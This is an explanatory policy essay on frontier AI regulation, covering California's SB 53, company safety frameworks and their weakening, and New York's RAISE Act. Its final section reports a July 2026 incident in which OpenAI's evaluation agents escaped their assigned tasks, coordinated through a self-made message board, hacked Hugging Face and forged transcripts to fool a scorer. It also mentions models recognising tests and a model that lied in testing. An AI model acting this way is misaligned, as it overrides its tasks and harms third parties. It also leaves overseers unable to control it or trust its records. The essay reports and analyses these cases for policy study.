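# Compliance-based and safety-research-based AI regulation: what each measures and whether either reduces catastrophic risk

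## Two ways to regulate a dangerous technology, and why their effect is hard to measure

Governments have begun to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence systems because of a few very large dangers, including mass-casualty weapons, AI systems that their operators cannot stop, and attacks on computer networks. Under some of the laws and public programmes they have set up, officials examine the developer's documents and conduct, while under others, officials or scientists working for them examine the AI system itself.

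Suppose a company has trained a new model and two inspectors visit. The first asks for the company's risk assessment. She checks that the company wrote it on time, published it, and carried out the steps it promised, including when each test was done and which manager signed it off. The second asks for access to the model. He spends three weeks trying to get useful advice on nerve agents from it, then has it break into a practice network and watches whether it stays inside that network. A company could pass the first inspection even if its model gave useful advice on nerve agents, and it could pass the second without any paperwork.

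The first visit is an example of *compliance-based regulation*, in which a company satisfies the rules by showing that it has the required documents, procedures and reports and that it followed them. The second is an example of *safety-research-based regulation*, in which rules or public programmes require or fund tests and research on how dangerous a system is and whether its safeguards work. One kind of test, a capability evaluation, measures what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a network attack. An alignment evaluation measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it stays within the scope it was given. A safeguard test measures how well the protections around the model hold when someone tries to defeat them.

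Most regimes mix the two approaches. Many developers now publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for, the thresholds it uses, and what it will do when a model reaches one. A law can make this framework binding, as California's SB 53 does. The company then runs the tests its framework requires, while the state's inspector may only need to check that the company followed the framework. Judging whether the law works requires assessing the testing, which is safety research, separately from the legal duty, which is compliance.

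### Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules

Scholars classified regulations by what they examine long before any were written for AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts them by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. The stages are planning, acting and producing outputs, which include both the goods the firm sells and its effects on others, such as pollution, injuries or safety.

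A *prescriptive* rule (also called "technology-based") applies at the acting stage. The government names the equipment a firm must install or the steps it must follow. A *performance standard* applies at the output stage. The government sets a result, such as a maximum exposure of workers to a chemical, and leaves the method to the firm. For consumer products, the standard can be a safety test that the product must pass. A *management-based* rule applies at the planning stage. The firm must study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Some rules also require it to carry out the plan, keep records, or allow audits.

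Food safety shows how a management-based rule works. For decades, American meat inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture added Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Under this system, each plant must chart its process from the moment food enters, list what could go wrong at every stage, and identify the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard. For each point, the plant sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do when a reading crosses the limit. The plant chooses the limits itself and needs no approval before it starts. Government inspectors may read the plan and records and take their own samples of the meat, so one agency holds the powers that belong to two separate inspectors in the AI example.

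Coglianese and Lazer also identify when each design works best. Prescriptive rules work well where firms are similar and their technology changes little, because one good solution then fits all of them for years. Performance standards work well where the government can measure the output, or something closely tied to it, at low cost. The case for management-based rules is strongest where the output is hard to measure and firms differ or their methods keep changing, because both other designs work poorly under those conditions. A firm knows its own process better than any official does, and requiring it to look for hazards may turn up some that it had no commercial reason to look for.

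Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, fit that last description fairly well. Laws usually identify them by revenue and the computing power used in training, so there are few of them, but their methods change from one model to the next, and nobody has an easy way to measure how much catastrophic harm a model will cause. It is therefore unsurprising that many AI rules are management-based. Coglianese and Lazer warn, however, that firms will probably not carry out costly measures that serve the public unless the regulator can get them to consider the public's interest in their planning and then act on the plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals shows how weak the link between planning and action can be. It requires firms to analyse their chemical use, write a plan to reduce it and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but it does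 not require them to follow the plan, and the public cannot read it.

Compliance-based AI regulation is therefore mostly management-based regulation, with checks focused on the plan and the records. Safety-research-based regulation is harder to classify. A capability evaluation is close to a performance standard when it is backed by a *release gate* (a rule that training, deployment or sale may not proceed until a stated safety condition is met). Without a gate or a threshold, the same evaluation only produces information. Publicly funded research, if it succeeds, makes dangerous outputs easier to measure. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, that would make performance standards workable in a field where they do not yet work well.

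### Activities, behaviour and outcomes

To judge whether a chosen design works, a regulator can use the causal chain in *Listening • Learning • Leading* (Coglianese 2015), a study for the energy regulator of the Canadian province of Alberta. The chain starts with the regulator as an organisation and its activities, which are rules, inspections and penalties. These may change how firms behave, and that change may lead first to intermediate outcomes and then to the ultimate one, such as fewer deaths, but any step can fail to produce the next.

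For an AI law, measures of activity would include the number of safety frameworks filed and the fines imposed. A change in behaviour would be a company running a test it would otherwise have skipped, or holding back a model. An intermediate outcome might be that attackers need weeks to defeat a safeguard they used to defeat in an afternoon. The ultimate outcome is that fewer people die or a disaster is prevented. Coglianese lists another kind of outcome, trust in the regulator and its perceived legitimacy, which a rule could improve without making anything less dangerous.

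Activities are easier to count than outcomes, and agencies tend to measure activities. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, cites work by Rainey and Han Chun, who found that regulatory agencies are less likely than other agencies to judge themselves by outcomes. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese complained that governments study proposed rules at length but pay little attention to rules already in force. He wanted indicators as close as possible to the problem the rule was meant to solve, and a research design that can show the rule caused the change. A randomised experiment is best for that purpose, followed by a statistical comparison that allows for other influences, and then matched case studies.

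All of them are hard to apply to frontier AI. A government cannot easily choose at random which of a handful of companies to regulate, and a company that sells one model worldwide may change it everywhere to satisfy one jurisdiction, which leaves no unregulated group for comparison. Even a visible change in behaviour may not be due to regulation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advisers from more than 30 countries, counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such efforts were still voluntary. If a law then requires a framework and a company produces one, the company might have done so anyway.

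### The catastrophic risks in question

*Catastrophic risk* means the chance of a single event that causes mass casualties or very large damage, and each law sets its own threshold for such an event. Four kinds of catastrophic risk matter most for the regulatory regimes of 2025 and 2026, and assessing them requires different evidence.

**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse** means that a person or group uses a model's help to make or use a weapon of one of these kinds. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such a weapon. It is hard to say how much the need for materials, equipment and laboratory skill still holds novices back.

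An AI model can carry out a **cyberattack** by finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, or help someone else do so. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself rather than only answering questions, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill, so a high score alone does not show whether the world has become more or less safe.

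**Loss of control** occurs when an AI system acts outside the authority of its developer or user in a way they cannot promptly stop. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which no one has a clear path to regaining control. Based on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at that time were not capable of this. The broader definition also includes episodes that end after a few days, which could still do very large damage.

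A developer's staff run a model for weeks or months before any customer sees it, often giving it access to the company's code and placing fewer restrictions on it. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could do harm during a test or while helping to build its successor. A rule that applies only when the model is sold cannot prevent any of this.

Companies do not give all four equal attention. Bengio and colleagues tabulate 12 frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025, and 11 of them name chemical or biological weapons in some form. Only those of xAI and the South Korean company Naver list loss of control under that name, although Google's covers misaligned models and several others cover autonomous operation. Six list the automation of AI research, a capability that developers would probably use internally first.

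### What an event-free decade can prove

Catastrophes are so rare that counting them is a poor way to test a rule meant to prevent them. Counting is more feasible for food poisoning. Coglianese and Lazer quote US estimates of 76 million illnesses and about 5,000 deaths a year linked to unsafe food, so a fall of a tenth would mean millions fewer illnesses. Chemical disasters happen far less often. The American rules on process safety, which require plants that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse and plan for accidents, followed the 1984 leak at Bhopal in India that killed more than 2,000 people. No regulator could wait for several more disasters like Bhopal to learn whether the rules worked.

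Even a decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that the probability *p* of a catastrophe is the same every year and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, an observer can rule out any value of *p* for which that chance is 5% or less. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%, because (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. To rule out an annual probability of 1%, the observer would need ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298, years without a catastrophe.

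| Annual probability of a catastrophe | Chance of ten years without one | Event-free years needed to rule it out at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 5% | 10 |
| 10% | 35% | 28 |
| 5% | 60% | 58 |
| 2% | 82% | 148 |
| 1% | 90% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,994 |

Suppose a law halves the danger, from 2% a year to 1%. That would be a large success, but the rows for 2% and 1% show that it raises the chance of a decade without a catastrophe only from 82% to 90%. Someone who started with even odds that the law had worked should, after ten years without a catastrophe, raise that estimate only to about 53%. At 1% a year, there is still almost a one in ten chance of a catastrophe within the decade, and if one happened, most people would call the law a failure even though it had halved the danger.

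All of this assumes a constant hazard, which makes the effect look easier to measure than it is. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Evidence about one year's models is a poor guide to the next year's, and a record of 298 years would mix systems with almost nothing in common.

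Smaller incidents are more frequent and so easier to count, but the count can be misleading because a law that makes companies report incidents will raise the number of reports even while the number of incidents falls.

### How closely a proxy tracks the danger

Regulators therefore rely on proxies, which are observable measures they hope rise and fall with the danger. A good proxy can be almost as useful as the real quantity. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide emissions, which a regulator can calculate from the fuel a plant burns instead of measuring them at the chimney. There is no similar formula for calculating the probability of a catastrophe from a safety framework or a test score.

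The first inspector uses documents and records as proxies. A complete file is evidence that the company went through the process, which may well have made it more careful. How much more careful depends on what was in the plan, and a company that writes its own thresholds can set them where they won't constrain it. Bengio and colleagues note that AI safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

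Test results measure danger more directly than compliance does, but they have different problems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is little evidence of how it will behave after release. Tests also cover only the dangers that someone thought to test for, and a worrying result reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

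Either approach may also regulate the wrong source of harm. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law-review essay from about 2023, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues ask of any proposed rule whether compliance is possible and whether it would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost. Their example is biological weapons. If language models add little to what a library offers, they argue, controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might achieve more than controls on models. That premise is harder to defend given what developers found in their own tests in 2025, but it still matters whether compliance would reduce the harm, because companies can fully obey a strict rule while the danger comes from something the rule doesn't cover.

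Four questions make it possible to compare regimes as different as a Californian statute and a British testing laboratory.

1. **Who is covered?** A threshold set by computing power or revenue leaves some developers out, and a duty that begins at release leaves out the months of internal use before it.
2. **What is measured?** It may be the existence of a document, the company's adherence to it, the model's abilities, its tendencies, or the strength of its safeguards. The person doing the measuring matters too. A conformity audit is an outside check that a company did what its rules or documents say, and an auditor can complete one without touching the model. An external evaluator tests the model or its safeguards directly.
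3. **What follows from a bad result?** The possibilities run from nothing, through a published report or a fine, to a release gate that keeps the model off the market. Some older industries put the burden on the company, which must present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
4. **What shows that danger fell?** A filed document is weak evidence. It is better to find that a company did something it would not have done without the rule, such as delaying a model, and better still to find that an attack which used to defeat a safeguard now fails when an outsider repeats it. A measured fall in deaths or damage would be the best evidence of all. Bengio and colleagues thought it too early, in February 2026, to assess in detail what the new laws in California, the European Union and South Korea would do to actual risk.

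## California's SB 53: company safety promises made legally binding

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law requires the largest companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's Attorney General can sue companies that do not.

### Which companies and which dangers

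The law has two tiers of developer. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Reaching that threshold would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

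A company that finds a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power could fall below both thresholds. In the law's opening findings, legislators acknowledged that smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, includes these findings. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

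SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
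- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item seems to exclude an attack in which a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious software but directs the attack itself, because the attack has human oversight, however much damage it does. The law also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

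### The duties, from framework to penalty

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. These include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies when a model reaches a threshold, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The framework must also cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

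Companies must also publish a transparency report for each new model, no later than the day they make the model available. Large developers must summarise in the report the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report may be part of a longer document, such as the *system card* that many companies publish with a model to describe its tests and limits.

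| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report for each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and results |
| Risk from internal use | None | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
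| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| False or misleading statements | Forbidden about catastrophic risk | Also forbidden about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Penalty under the act's penalty section | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The summaries of internal use cover the months before release, which many rules do not. Companies send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. A company may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must explain the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

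Officials depend heavily on employees to learn what the documents leave out, because the act gives them no power to enter a company or examine a model. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Engineers outside the safety teams lack this protection, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them.

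Only the Attorney General can seek the penalties, and their size depends on the severity of the violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company had broken its safety promises might cost it more than the fine.

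### No required level of safety

SB 53 leaves each company to set its own limit on how dangerous a model it may release. Suppose two companies train models that give a novice the same small but measurable help with a nerve agent. The first company's framework forbids releasing any model that gives measurable help. The second's forbids release only if a novice could finish the weapon without further assistance. If both companies release their models, only the first breaks the law, although the danger is the same.

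This gives companies a reason to promise less. A precise commitment with a number and a deadline is easier to break than a commitment to take "appropriate" measures, and a prosecutor can more easily prove the violation. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, because the second company could not truthfully claim that its model gave no help, but it could still release the model.

The legal duty is therefore almost entirely compliance-based, and companies decide how good the tests they run under their own frameworks are. The act also includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research, but this depends on state funding, and its remit is much wider than catastrophic risk.

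### What the frameworks commit companies to

SB 53 enforces whatever a company has written in its framework, so the law's effect depends on how much the frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, and they took their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and gave vague wording such as "we may consider" a lower score than a firm commitment. They weighted the criteria and grouped them into four equally weighted areas.

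The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
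| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Applying safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy practices such as independent risk officers and internal audit from banks or airlines but mostly have not. The ceiling for analysis is low probably because nobody has yet worked out good methods for setting an acceptable level of AI risk and measuring a model against it. A law could require better governance today, but better analysis may need more research first.

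Several of the lowest scores are directly relevant to whether a prosecutor could enforce the promises. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attackers get past them. None stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50%, for their policies on halting development when safeguards fall short. xAI said it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and companies mostly described plans for research.

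These scores measure what companies wrote down. A company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests, and it could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. The scores also depend on judgement. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that looks at a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. None of this makes the frameworks look more enforceable, because SB 53 enforces written commitments.

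### Rewriting a promise before it binds

A company can also change its framework. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need the state's approval, and nothing prevents the new version from being weaker.

Companies were weakening their frameworks before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's frameworks from February and August 2025. In February, xAI committed to having outside testers try to defeat its safeguards, but in August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also added a provision that lets it weigh the extra risk from a model against the risk that competitors' models already pose.

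In the best-known change, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version in February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead relies on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

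Anthropic argued that a pause by one company does little good if others with weaker protections continue. The careful company would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models, and the least careful would set the pace. The previous version already contained a milder form of this reasoning. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

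The argument is plausible for any single company, but if every developer accepts it, none will pause, however dangerous the models become. Stelling and colleagues cite researchers who fear that companies will all lower their standards if those standards depend on what competitors do. Governments often solve such problems by imposing the same minimum on everyone, so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. SB 53 does not do this, because it holds each company only to its own promises. To Anthropic's credit, it explained its change at length, which the other two companies had not done for theirs.

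It is also unclear whether SB 53 ever covered the old pledge. Anthropic had published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, just before the law took effect. A company with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where the Attorney General may not be able to enforce them. OpenAI adopted the same arrangement a few months later.

A company can also leave its framework's wording unchanged and interpret it narrowly. Modelrepublic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, saying the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. This happened before SB 53 took effect. Under the law, a court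 might have to decide whether such an interpretation was reasonable.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In its first complaint, which Fortune (2026) covered in February, it argued that OpenAI's long-standing safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required extra safeguards for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had treated the model as a high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

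In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its official framework under SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each of these except manipulation, OpenAI set out three tiers of increasing danger. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control, for example, if it can do sustained, complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its written reasoning.

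The new document shows that SB 53 changed at least OpenAI's written policy. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The new document uses figures close to the law's, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it covers much smaller disasters.

The second complaint, in September, was about whether OpenAI had used those tiers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* the group's claim that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The group emphasized the missing loss-of-control assessment most, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Tyler Johnston,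 who founded the Midas Project, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," but added that they must then follow those rules.

The framework's wording supports the complaint less clearly than the news report suggests. Forlini described a commitment to assess every new model in four categories and give it a tier in each. The framework has no tiers for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", and it also describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI promised to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model.

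The Midas Project has a stronger argument based on the statute, which requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of the assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. If OpenAI placed Astra in a tier, the law appears to require the company to summarise that result. If OpenAI did not assign a tier, it would have to argue that tiers were inappropriate or impracticable for this model, or that its other tests served the same purpose.

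OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It pointed to its system cards and said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It had assessed both GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and placed Astra at "critical", the top level, for cyber risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on alignment. A revision of 9 September added a warning that finding no failures in tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI had published evidence relevant to loss of control, but an outsider could not use it to tell which of the company's own danger levels the model had reached for that risk.

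The Midas Project is a private group, so its reading of the law is not an official finding. Only the Attorney General could seek penalties over the complaint, and OpenAI would pay at most $3 million if a court treated each of the three releases as one violation. The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition.

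### The case for "trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 see its modest requirements as deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but that serious harm may occur if they wait for good evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the results. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and later laws can build on what they learn.

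This is close to the general case for management-based regulation. A legislature setting a numerical limit on AI risk in 2025 would have had little basis for choosing the number, and the scores for risk analysis suggest that companies had not found one either. Even a weak framework is more useful when published, because outsiders can compare it with others and complain when a company departs from it. The Midas Project could make its September complaint only because OpenAI had published the document.

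The strength of this argument depends on how well companies are checked. California officials can read reports, hear from whistleblowers and go to court, but SB 53 gives them no access to the models and no laboratory to test them in. The evidence is also hard to compare because each company chooses its own thresholds and tests. The public cannot see the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the state, and the state's yearly reports will cover only incidents and whistleblower reports, anonymised and combined. Danger tiers applied to all of a company's releases would show whether its models were becoming more dangerous, so leaving them out weakens the case for the law, even if it was legal to do so.

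Ziosi and her colleagues accept some of this. They write that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and they call SB 53 a first step. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the law. Companies have also called for more. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

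If SB 53 is a way of gathering evidence, it should be judged by whether it improves later rules, and it is too soon to know. For the risk from models already in use, it matters more whether the law has led companies to run tests they would have skipped or hold back models they would have released. OpenAI's new framework is a change in behaviour, but a small one if the company kept assessing its models under the old policy, as the Midas Project claims.

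### What New York's RAISE Act adds

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. According to the governor's announcement, they will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, whereas California normally allows 15 days from discovery. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but rises to $3 million for later ones.

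New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report every year. Permanent staff who compare every company's documents could notice a missing assessment without waiting for a non-profit to complain. *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, October 2026) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) report that developers must register from November 2026 and that the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also built on California's model and requires developers to use outside auditors.

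## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: a test of both approaches

Six months after California's SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. No human directed the attack. It was the first serious trial of the law's reporting rules. It also showed that testing can cause harm, because the attack grew out of a test of dangerous capabilities.

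*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the event from the agents' records. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. On 7 and 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but on the evening of 8 July one set up a message board that others could find. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day as many of the runs ended.

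Hugging Face's own reconstruction gives slightly different dates. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and found that the agents were active inside its systems for about two and a half days. The agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, and Hugging Face reported no effect on its other customer-facing models and data. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

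### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report any *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An event qualifies if it meets any one of the definition's four criteria.

| Limb | What must have happened | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
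| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, materialises and causes harm | No reported harm close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Agents acted outside OpenAI's control, but with no reported injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

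The first three limbs apply only after harm has occurred. Agents had acted for days in ways that OpenAI neither authorised nor stopped, but under the law a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt.

The deception clause is the only one that can cover a near miss, and it contains the law's exclusion for tests. Deception does not count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than an exemption for all evaluations. OpenAI designed the July runs to find out whether agents could hack their assigned targets. Wijk and colleagues found that agents also researched how to forge or delete parts of their own transcripts, the records of what they had done, and that about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined contained successful forgeries. Nothing suggests that OpenAI designed the test to elicit forged records, so the exclusion may not apply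 to the forgeries.

OpenAI would still have good arguments that the deception limb did not apply. All the forgeries were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer into passing them, which is arguably different from subverting the company's monitoring. The act also does not specify what would demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A few forged lines in a test record might not be enough, though hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack on a real company might be. But the attack and the forgeries are separate conduct, and a court would have to decide whether to consider them together.

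State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Both statements fit the first three limbs, but neither, as quoted, addresses deception. Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of forged transcripts.

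OpenAI did not take a position either. In CalMatters' transcript of the same hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), John Lindsay, who leads OpenAI's work with governments and others on security, said that "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings and that he could not yet classify the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, complained that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about serious cyberattacks that caused less than a billion dollars in damage.

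### What a report would have contained, and what investigators found

A report to the state would have been brief. The act's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI knew about the attack by 21 July, so its 15 days to report would have run out by 5 August. The public could not have requested a copy, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law.

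By announcing the attack voluntarily, OpenAI therefore told more people about it, and sooner, than the law required. But companies can delay voluntary announcements or say nothing. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

The outside investigation produced far more detail than any filing would have. Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw written reasoning. One finding about the cause was that OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks, in which the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. These agents were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat, and they shared an interest in a method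 that would work on every task.

The investigators also documented unplanned cooperation among the agents. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though their reasoning shows they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. Researchers run alignment evaluations to find this kind of evidence, but OpenAI had set out only to measure capabilities.

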